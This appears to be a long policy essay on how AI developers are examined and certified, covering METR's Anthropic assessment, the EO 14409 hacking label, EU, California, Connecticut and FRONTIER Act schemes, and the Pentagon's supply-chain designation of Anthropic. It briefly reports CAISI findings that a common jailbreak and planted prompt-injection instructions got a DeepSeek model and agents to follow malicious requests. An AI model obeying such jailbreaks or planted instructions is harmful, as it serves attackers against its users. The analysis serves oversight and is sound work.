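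Anthropic did redact much of the longer assessment, including "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to say when its findings depended on something it couldn't show, and it published a table of what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can see roughly how the benchmark scores led to 1.9, but METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are redacted, as Cotra notes, so the public has only METR's opinion on that point.

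A committee of the UK's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. The company's head of UK and Ireland declined on 4 December in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). The company's worry about its rivals is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to officials who can keep it secret.

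METR also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Refusing fees removes one reason to favour the companies, but METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Bot Mutiny reported that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. That was probably one of the easier things to check from company records, but METR had no power to insist on it.

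### Why the UK institute does not call systems safe

The UK's AI Security Institute has the standing of a government department behind it, but it doesn't certify AI systems as safe. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and described itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute's evaluations do not formally designate systems as "safe" or "unsafe". The institute has explained that it considers the science "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify with confidence that a system is safe.

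The institute describes an evaluation as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, summarised the institute's other reasons: its tests are meant to give early warning of possible harm and to supplement other oversight, it isn't a regulator, and the developer still decides whether to release a system.

The scientific reason is the stronger one, because Parliament could make the institute a regulator without improving its tests. The science has advanced since the institute began, but so have the models, and Kinniment and colleagues found that measurement was getting harder in at least one important area.

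The institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential, so that developers can't prepare for the tests. This is sensible, but it means that outsiders can't estimate how often a dangerous model would pass, and they would need that estimate to interpret a mark. A company that advertises "tested by the UK government" would be telling the truth, but many customers would take it to mean that the company's models are safe, which the institute has been careful not to say.

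### What a public examiner could certify today

With a legal right of access, a public examiner could certify that a developer ran particular tests on a particular version of a model and reported all the results it had on record. It could also certify that the safeguards were switched on, how long skilled attackers took to get past them, and that experts with a stated amount of time and computing power failed to get the model to show a particular dangerous ability. This last statement needs the most care, since a buyer will be tempted to read it as saying that the model lacks the ability. Each certificate would have to name the version it covered and lapse when that version changed.

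An examiner can usually be more confident in rejecting a claim than in confirming it. One successful attack disproves the claim "nobody can get past our filter", no matter how many other attacks have failed. METR's most useful findings about Anthropic also identified faults. One report didn't support its conclusion, and another understated the company's own estimate. A public body could routinely publish such corrections, including for companies that never applied for a mark.

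For rare disasters, the best an examiner can do now is review each step of the developer's argument and publish which steps it checked and which it took on trust. METR's agreement that the risk from the July models was low is an informed opinion that a buyer has good reason to take seriously. But a government that labeled a model "safe" based on such an opinion would be vouching for a failure rate that nobody has measured.

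## What do the public marks for AI developers attest?

The schemes governments have set up or proposed so far for AI developers attest much less than safety. One labels a model as dangerous, others show that a company has made a promise or written a plan, and the most ambitious would give a private examiner's opinion of the plan. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), there is no independent way to tell frontier companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones. Whether any of these schemes could change that depends on what it attests, who decides, who pays, how much the public can see, and what would happen to the people responsible for a false pass.

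### An American label for dangerous models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It created a label, "covered frontier model", that is closer to a warning than to a seal of approval. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to design classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, decides how capable a model must be to receive the label.

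The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies for the label. The developer can then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order rules out using this section to create any mandatory licence or pre-clearance, so a developer can decline to take part and release its model anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short. Thirty days is short for a review, given that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question.

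A model is labelled a "covered frontier model" if it is good at hacking. A buyer can learn nothing from the label about the model's safeguards, how careful its developer is, or other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A model without the label may be harmless, or its developer may never have asked for a test. But a company could truthfully advertise that national security officials had reviewed its model, and many customers would take this as approval.

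If officials fail to label a dangerous model, that is the warning-label equivalent of a false pass. The order sets no penalty for that failure and gives injured people no new right to sue. Taxpayers cover the government's costs through existing budgets.

The public can see very little of the Trump administration's AI framework. An official said in August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A coalition from the left and right asked for its publication, and Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The White House had still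 not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, as the UK's institute does, but this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. Buyers can't interpret a statement that a model went through the framework unless they know how much access officials get and what officials do with the results. They also can't infer anything from a developer's decision to take part if they don't know which developers did.

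### Europe's CE mark and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides a mark for high-risk AI systems but not for the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants, grades exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that built it) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The provider then signs a declaration that the system conforms and attaches the CE mark, which PIP also put on its breast implants.

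For most uses, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied the official technical standards. AI in medical devices and other regulated products follows the rules for those products, which often require a notified body too. A buyer can tell who did the assessment by checking whether a notified body's identification number follows the letters CE. A school that doesn't know this may think its exam-grading software was examined independently when only the provider assessed it.

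The provider pays for the assessment and usually chooses the notified body if it needs one. The public can look up many of the systems in an EU database. A large provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Notified bodies that neglect their duties can also face fines. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and as late as August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

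General-purpose models get no CE mark. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model may have to put the mark on the tool, but the mark covers the tool's use in hiring, not whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

Developers of general-purpose models have instead had to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce their large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines on the same scale as those for high-risk systems.

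Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A signature shows that a company has promised to follow the code, not that it has done so. Even careless companies have reason to sign, because signing takes little effort and the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

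Suppose half of developers are careful, and that 95% of careful developers and 85% of careless ones sign the code. A signature should then raise a buyer's confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to only 53%, while a refusal should lower it to 25%. Even a refusal is ambiguous, because a careful company may refuse if it thinks the code is bad law.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must generally have qualified outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. These evaluations may be more useful than the signature itself, because they could give buyers hard information that the signature doesn't.

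### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, grants no mark. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

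A company that complies with SB 53 has shown that it has a plan, but the plan may be poor. The law still makes the company's statements more believable than statements that carry no penalty, because breaking a published promise can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though evidence of a violation could also help customers and investors who sue. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. If outsiders can't test what companies disclose, the state will struggle to verify it.

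### Private certifiers with a public licence

Other proposals would have the government oversee private examiners, who would judge the developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which criticises this approach, traces it to two scholars. Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to safety standards. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed a voluntary version that he compared to bank supervision. It would protect certified developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

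Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than the companies do, and that technical rules written into law soon go out of date. So the government would set the outcome it wants, and competing independent verification organisations (IVOs) would work out how to test for it. The government's licence is accreditation in the strict sense, because it attests to the IVO's competence and independence, while the IVO's certificate covers the developer. Buyers who see a state's name on the certificate could easily miss this difference.

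Fathom, a nonprofit that drafted model laws for IVOs, encourages buyers to see the certificate as a sign of exceptional safety. Under Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, companies that pass would earn a "gold standard" seal, and a state could add protection from lawsuits. Digital Watch's conference summary, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, describes this protection as a rebuttable presumption that the company had met a heightened standard of care. A court would assume the company had been careful unless an injured person proved otherwise.

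Fathom backed a Californian bill, SB 813, which would have shielded developers from such lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed, but AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has gone further. Its General Assembly created a pilot scheme in *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) and then replaced it with a similar version, which the governor signed on 2 June, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The new version runs from October 2027 to March 2031, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and developers can choose whether to have their models verified.

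Each IVO that applies must name the risks it will check and propose, for each one, its own definition of an acceptable level, ways to measure it, and targets. Two models could therefore both be "verified" in Connecticut even if one examiner checked data privacy and the other checked physical injury, or if one accepted ten times as much risk as the other. The examiners' methods could differ too. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that some firms in this field attack systems to find weaknesses, some bring in doctors or hiring managers to judge them, and some sell platforms on which organisations run their own tests.

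The section of the first act that set up the pilot does not mention a seal. But Fathom announced that companies would earn "a trusted seal of approval", and Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* also described seals of approval. A customer who reads about a state-approved seal is unlikely to look up which risks it covers.

The legal reward is modest. Under the first act, a developer could use its verification as evidence only when a private party sued over personal injury or property damage, and only for harms within the scope the state had approved. The evidence was not admissible in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency. A developer also could not use the evidence if it had behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

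An IVO could lose the state's approval if a model it had verified caused the kind of harm it was supposed to check for and the accident exposed a serious weakness in its methods. This penalty is reasonable for ordinary injuries, which happen often enough to reveal a bad IVO. It would do little about rare disasters, which may not happen during a pilot of three and a half years.

### The FRONTIER Act

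The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make examination compulsory for the largest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor as of 17 September.

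The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two layers of examination. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year to check that it was following the plan. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which the Foundation for American Innovation explains would judge whether the plan would be adequate if the company followed it. A buyer would need both results, because a company could pass the audit with a bad plan, or satisfy the IVO with a good plan and then ignore it.

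A model counts as adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is quite different from what most people mean by "safe". Suppose a model has expected benefits of $300 billion and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $20 trillion. If officials simply multiplied the chance by the cost, they would put the risk at $200 billion, and the model would meet the standard. Bystanders might reasonably object to a 1% chance of disaster when most of the benefits go to others.

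The bill defines an assessment as a review of the company's safety plan, governance, monitoring and precautions, so whether every IVO had to test models itself would depend on later regulations. An IVO could still choose to run tests, since the bill gives it access to the company's systems. Verification would therefore not necessarily be "an independent crash test of the products", as a member of Fathom called it in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about an earlier draft.

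The Commerce Department would publish a list of registered developers, but there would be no seal. To join the list, a company would file its name, address, main owners and contacts, and pay a fee. Some customers might mistake it for a list of approved developers.

At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the department and the company at the same time. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials could read the full report and review any redaction they thought too broad. This would partly solve the problem that METR had with Anthropic's redactions, because someone outside the company could check what was missing.

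Several other provisions deal with problems that have undermined older marks:

- If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it has seven days to report this.
- The department can order an extra assessment to reproduce or check an IVO's findings.
- An IVO loses its licence if models it verified fall short of the standard, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make.
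- A developer that breaks its duties can be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation lasts.

The bill would protect the IVO, but not the developer, from lawsuits. If a verified model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. They could not win orders like those the French courts made against TÜV Rheinland. Without this immunity, a single disaster could bankrupt any IVO, so few firms might take on the work. But with it, the main penalty for a careless or dishonest IVO would be losing its licence.

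The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department could raise this threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, the department would have to ask Congress to lower it. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic risk, a provision its sponsors aim at laws like SB 53, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

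### Why a legal shield attracts careless developers

A mark that protects its holder in court is worth the most to companies that don't deserve it. In the earlier example, the careful developer has one chance in a thousand of causing a serious accident in a year, and the careless one has one chance in fifty. If an accident led to $10 billion in damages, the careful developer would pay an average of $10 million a year and the careless one $200 million. Full protection would therefore be worth twenty times as much to the careless developer. The ratio would be even higher where only negligent companies are liable, because the careful developer would probably have won its case anyway.

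This can reverse Spence's condition, which is that the mark must appeal more to careful companies than to careless ones. Suppose the mark also brings either company $50 million in extra sales, and the government uses the strict test, which passes 90% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones. The table shows each company's expected gain from applying, before subtracting the cost.

| Legal reward | Careful developer | Careless developer |
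|---|---|---|
| None | $45 million | $15 million |
| Evidence that lowers a victim's chance of winning from 100% to 90% | $46 million | $21 million |
| A complete shield | $54 million | $75 million |

With a weak legal reward or none, a $30 million fee would deter only the careless company. If the legal shield were complete, any fee that deterred the careless company would also deter the careful one, unless the extra sales exceeded $85 million. Under the lax test, which passes 80% of careless companies, the extra sales would have to exceed about $1.5 billion.

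The shield also increases what a careless developer would pay a dishonest certifier for a false pass, and it weakens the incentive to be careful. By becoming careful, the careless developer could save an average of $190 million a year in damages without the shield, but nothing with it, as long as it keeps the mark.

Supporters fairly reply that few companies will apply to a voluntary scheme without some reward. A shield also gives up less than it seems to in the worst cases, since a company that causes a trillion-dollar disaster can't pay for it whatever a court decides. But these points favour a small reward like Connecticut's over a complete shield. A rebuttable presumption falls somewhere in between, depending on how easily an injured person can overcome it. Overcoming it is hard in practice because much of the evidence would be inside the company.

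### Who should hire the examiner?

AI Frontiers' main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay the IVOs that certify them, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors under the old system. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the result of its annual compliance audit. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Neither provision would stop a developer from switching to a different auditor or IVO the next year.

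The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. Suppose an IVO's future business is worth 100 to it, and a client that fails will leave for a rival. With ten equal clients, failing one costs the IVO 10. By the earlier inequality, *B* < δ · *d* · *R*, an IVO with a patience (δ) of 0.9 will refuse to give that client a false pass only if the chance of discovery (*d*) is above 11%. With two clients, the loss is 50 and the chance must be above 56%. With one client, even certain discovery would not be enough. The bill's $10 billion threshold would apply to only a few companies, so several competing IVOs might each have one or two clients.

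As an alternative, AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judges a company to be careful pays for the accidents. In the running example, a policy covering $10 billion in damages would cost the insurer an average of $200 million a year for the careless developer and $10 million for the careful one. An insurer that charged the careless developer the careful one's price would lose an average of $190 million a year, a far larger penalty than most certifiers face. Buyers would also learn more from the premium than from a pass, if the insurer published it.

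Insurers have other reasons to make their clients safer. LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that lower risks let an insurer win customers with cheaper policies, and that every accident it prevents after selling a policy saves it money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that monitor how their customers drive.

But insurers lack the same information as other outsiders. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the safety controls those customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' precautions. The paper is about companies that use AI, but a developer's precautions are at least as hard for an insurer to see.

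Rare disasters are a problem for insurers too. An insurer that charged the careless developer far too little would still have an 82% chance of avoiding a serious accident for ten years, and its managers might collect bonuses throughout. Insurers also limit their payouts. If a disaster cost $1 trillion and the policy covered $10 billion, the insurer would bear only 1% of the loss and would have little reason to spend more on preventing it.

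Fathom's main reply to doubts about independence is that the government can take away an IVO's licence. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in Fathom's statement on the FRONTIER Act that competing verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". This may well work for common harms, because customers and officials would notice which verifiers' certificates were followed by injuries. For catastrophes, the government would have to repeat assessments instead of waiting for outcomes. The FRONTIER Act allows repeat assessments but does not require them, and it does not say that a different IVO must carry them out.

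Supporters have also accepted part of the case against voluntary schemes. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Compulsory verification would stop careless companies from avoiding examination, although they could still shop for a lenient examiner. Fathom leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. A single IVO would end the shopping, but it would also end the competition that supporters rely on to keep standards up to date.

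The two proposals are more compatible than the argument between them suggests. Fathom lists access to insurance among the rewards for verification, and an insurer needs someone to examine developers before it can set a price. If the insurer hired the IVO, the IVO would be working for a client that loses money when a developer is wrongly passed, at least up to the policy limit. For disasters that exceed that limit, the government could assign IVOs at random and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. No scheme so far uses either arrangement.

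### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it attests | Who decides | Who pays | What the public sees | Cost of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | A model is very good at hacking | The NSA's director | Taxpayers | Almost nothing | No penalty for missing a dangerous model |
| EU CE mark for high-risk systems | The system meets the AI Act's requirements for its intended use | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | The provider | The mark, and often a database entry | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
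| EU code of practice | The developer has promised to follow the code | The developer | The developer | The code and who signed it | Fines of up to 3% of turnover for breaking the underlying law |
| California's SB 53 (no mark) | The developer has published a safety plan | The developer, which the state can check | The developer | The plan and reports on models | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Connecticut's pilot (from October 2027) | A model meets one IVO's standard for particular risks | An IVO that the state has approved | Probably the developer | Which models an IVO has verified | The IVO can lose its approval, and a developer that misled it can't use the verification in court |
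| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The developer's precautions make a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | A federally licensed IVO | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | The IVO can lose its licence but is immune from most lawsuits |

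## Is the state a disinterested judge of AI developers?

The governments that would issue these marks also buy AI systems, compete with one another to build them, and have disputes with the companies that make them. Officials can therefore have reasons to want a developer to look better or worse than it is.

| The state's role | Reason to be too kind | Reason to be too harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | It relies on the system and doesn't want to replace it | It wants better terms and can threaten the developer with a bad mark |
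| Promoter of national industry | The developer is domestic and sells abroad | The developer is a foreign rival |
| User of hacking tools | It wants to go on using a model that is good at hacking | Calling a model dangerous gives its agencies early access, or a say in who else gets it |
| Political ally or opponent | The developer supports the government | The developer criticises it |

A government's bias is much harder to correct for than a newspaper's, because readers can learn which way a newspaper leans, while a government can be biased both for and against the same company. Most of the documented cases are American, because the United States has most of the frontier developers and its agencies have dealt with them the most.

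### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main tester of AI models, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, after a period in which the White House put speed first to beat China, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

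A promoter's bias should be easiest to see in its evaluations of foreign rivals. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. A common jailbreaking technique got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were processing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

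The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be explained by a few harsh judgements. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, so outsiders can repeat any test whose questions are public. Bias is more likely in the choice of what to measure. CAISI tested how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of events, but ran no matching test for the US government's. Some of the American models were also closed services, which can have extra safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. A buyer has good reason to believe the measurements, but three models from one company can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

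### The NSA's conflicting roles

Executive Order 14409 is meant to promote both innovation and security in AI, which can conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. It also objects that nobody outside has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake.

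Having one government body set a standard and judge who meets it isn't always harmful. Los Angeles County decided what a restaurant needed for an A and also inspected the kitchens. But a restaurant owner could read the rules and argue that an inspector had applied them wrongly, while the NSA's threshold is classified.

The NSA is also a likely user of the models it judges, because it breaks into foreign networks. In April 2026, news outlets reported that it had begun using Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability. The label can give officials early access to a model, so an agency that wants to see new hacking tools early has a reason to set the threshold low. But it also has a reason to set the threshold high if the White House wants American companies to release models quickly. Outsiders who can't see the threshold can't tell which reason had more influence on it.

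### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest evidence of a state's mixed motives comes from a negative mark. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025, and identified no supply chain risk from it until March 2026.

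In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. He said he would designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

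Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, though the government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive to say "I think we are very close here".

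The Pentagon did have a reasonable worry, because a commander can't rely on a tool that may refuse to work in the middle of an operation. Michael's memo said that Anthropic could alter the model's safeguards, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record connected this episode with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

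Anthropic gave evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that the real danger was sabotage of a future version, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it and decides when to install it.

Hegseth's two threats are less contradictory than they look, because a customer can depend heavily on a supplier it doesn't trust. Michael's email is harder to explain, because if the Pentagon feared hidden sabotage, a signed contract would not have made Claude any safer.

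### What the courts decided

Hegseth used two different laws, and two federal courts reviewed the results.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
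| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law, but held that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, the court did not doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions".

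Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases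 since 2018.

### What the designation tells other buyers

The D.C. Circuit reads the surviving designation to mean that Anthropic could change Claude in ways that would stop it doing what the Pentagon wants. Much the same is true of any developer that trains its own models. The designation doesn't mean that Claude is unsafe for a hospital or a bank.

Even so, more than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Some of these customers may have doubted Claude's safety, but others were probably afraid of losing their own government contracts. An official mark can therefore affect sales even when it doesn't change what buyers believe about the product.

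How much a buyer should learn from a bad mark depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose 10 of 100 suppliers are unreliable, and a neutral agency designates 8 of those and, by mistake, 2 of the other 90. A designated supplier is then 80% likely to be unreliable. Now suppose all 100 have publicly defied the agency, and it still designates the 8 unreliable suppliers but, because it also punishes defiance, designates 27 of the reliable ones instead of 2. A designated supplier is then only 23% likely to be unreliable. That is still higher than the original 10%, so the mark is somewhat informative, but a buyer who doesn't know about the quarrel will trust it far too much.

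The dispute may be better evidence about Anthropic's intent than about its models. The company estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it could have avoided the dispute by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms. Risking that much revenue to keep two restrictions is evidence of good intent, though the evidence is weaker if Anthropic expected to win in court or to attract customers and staff who admired its stand.

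### Why a government might still judge honestly

Governments also have a strong reason to be careful, because they bear much of the loss from a disaster. Suppose that approving the careless developer would bring a country $5 billion a year in investment and exports, but that each year the developer has a one-in-fifty chance of causing an accident that would cost the country $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion a year, so a government that counted all of it would refuse. But a minister who expects to answer for only a tenth of the loss will weigh $2 billion against $5 billion and approve. Governments may also ignore harm to people in other countries entirely.

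The Trump administration has shown that fear of a disaster can outweigh the wish to promote an industry. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

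Officials who wanted American companies to win were unlikely to slow one down without a serious concern, so their request for a limited release is good evidence that they thought the model was dangerous. The evidence would be stronger if the government had no other stake, but the request also gave officials a say over who could use a powerful hacking tool.

Supporters of public testing can also reply that career scientists, not politicians, would run the tests. This is a sensible safeguard if the scientists' jobs are secure, but Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was pushed out after four days as director of CAISI, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials could reasonably have worried about his ties to companies he would be testing, but a director who can lose the job that fast has little protection when a test result is unwelcome. A fixed term, and a rule that CAISI publish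 its results whether or not officials like them, would give the director more protection.

Protecting the testers also does little good if politicians can ignore them. The Pentagon's vetting of Anthropic took 18 months, and Hegseth overrode its practical effect within a week. The two decisions did not strictly contradict each other, because the vetting covered the company's fitness for classified work, not its contract terms. But other buyers would have had trouble telling which decision reflected an expert's opinion of the product.

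### Published criteria

If a government publishes the standard for a mark, outsiders can check whether it applied the standard fairly. The White House chose not to publish the standard for its voluntary tests of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models. At present, outsiders cannot tell whether a company got that status because it protects important infrastructure or because it has friends in government.

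The Anthropic case shows how much the wording of the criteria matters. Section 3252 specified what kind of threat the Secretary should look for and required him to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered. Lin could therefore check the Secretary's decision against the law and find that he had not given that explanation. The 2018 law was also public, but the D.C. Circuit read the word "manipulate" broadly enough to cover a supplier's ordinary control over its own product.

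In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has increased uncertainty for contractors. If nearly any supplier could meet the definition of a risk, a buyer learns little from hearing that one of them did.

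A government can publish useful criteria without revealing its test questions. It could say, for example, that a model is covered if it can break into a specified type of network without human help in at least a specified share of trials. Developers would know the criterion but not which networks officials would use in the test.

### Outside assessors

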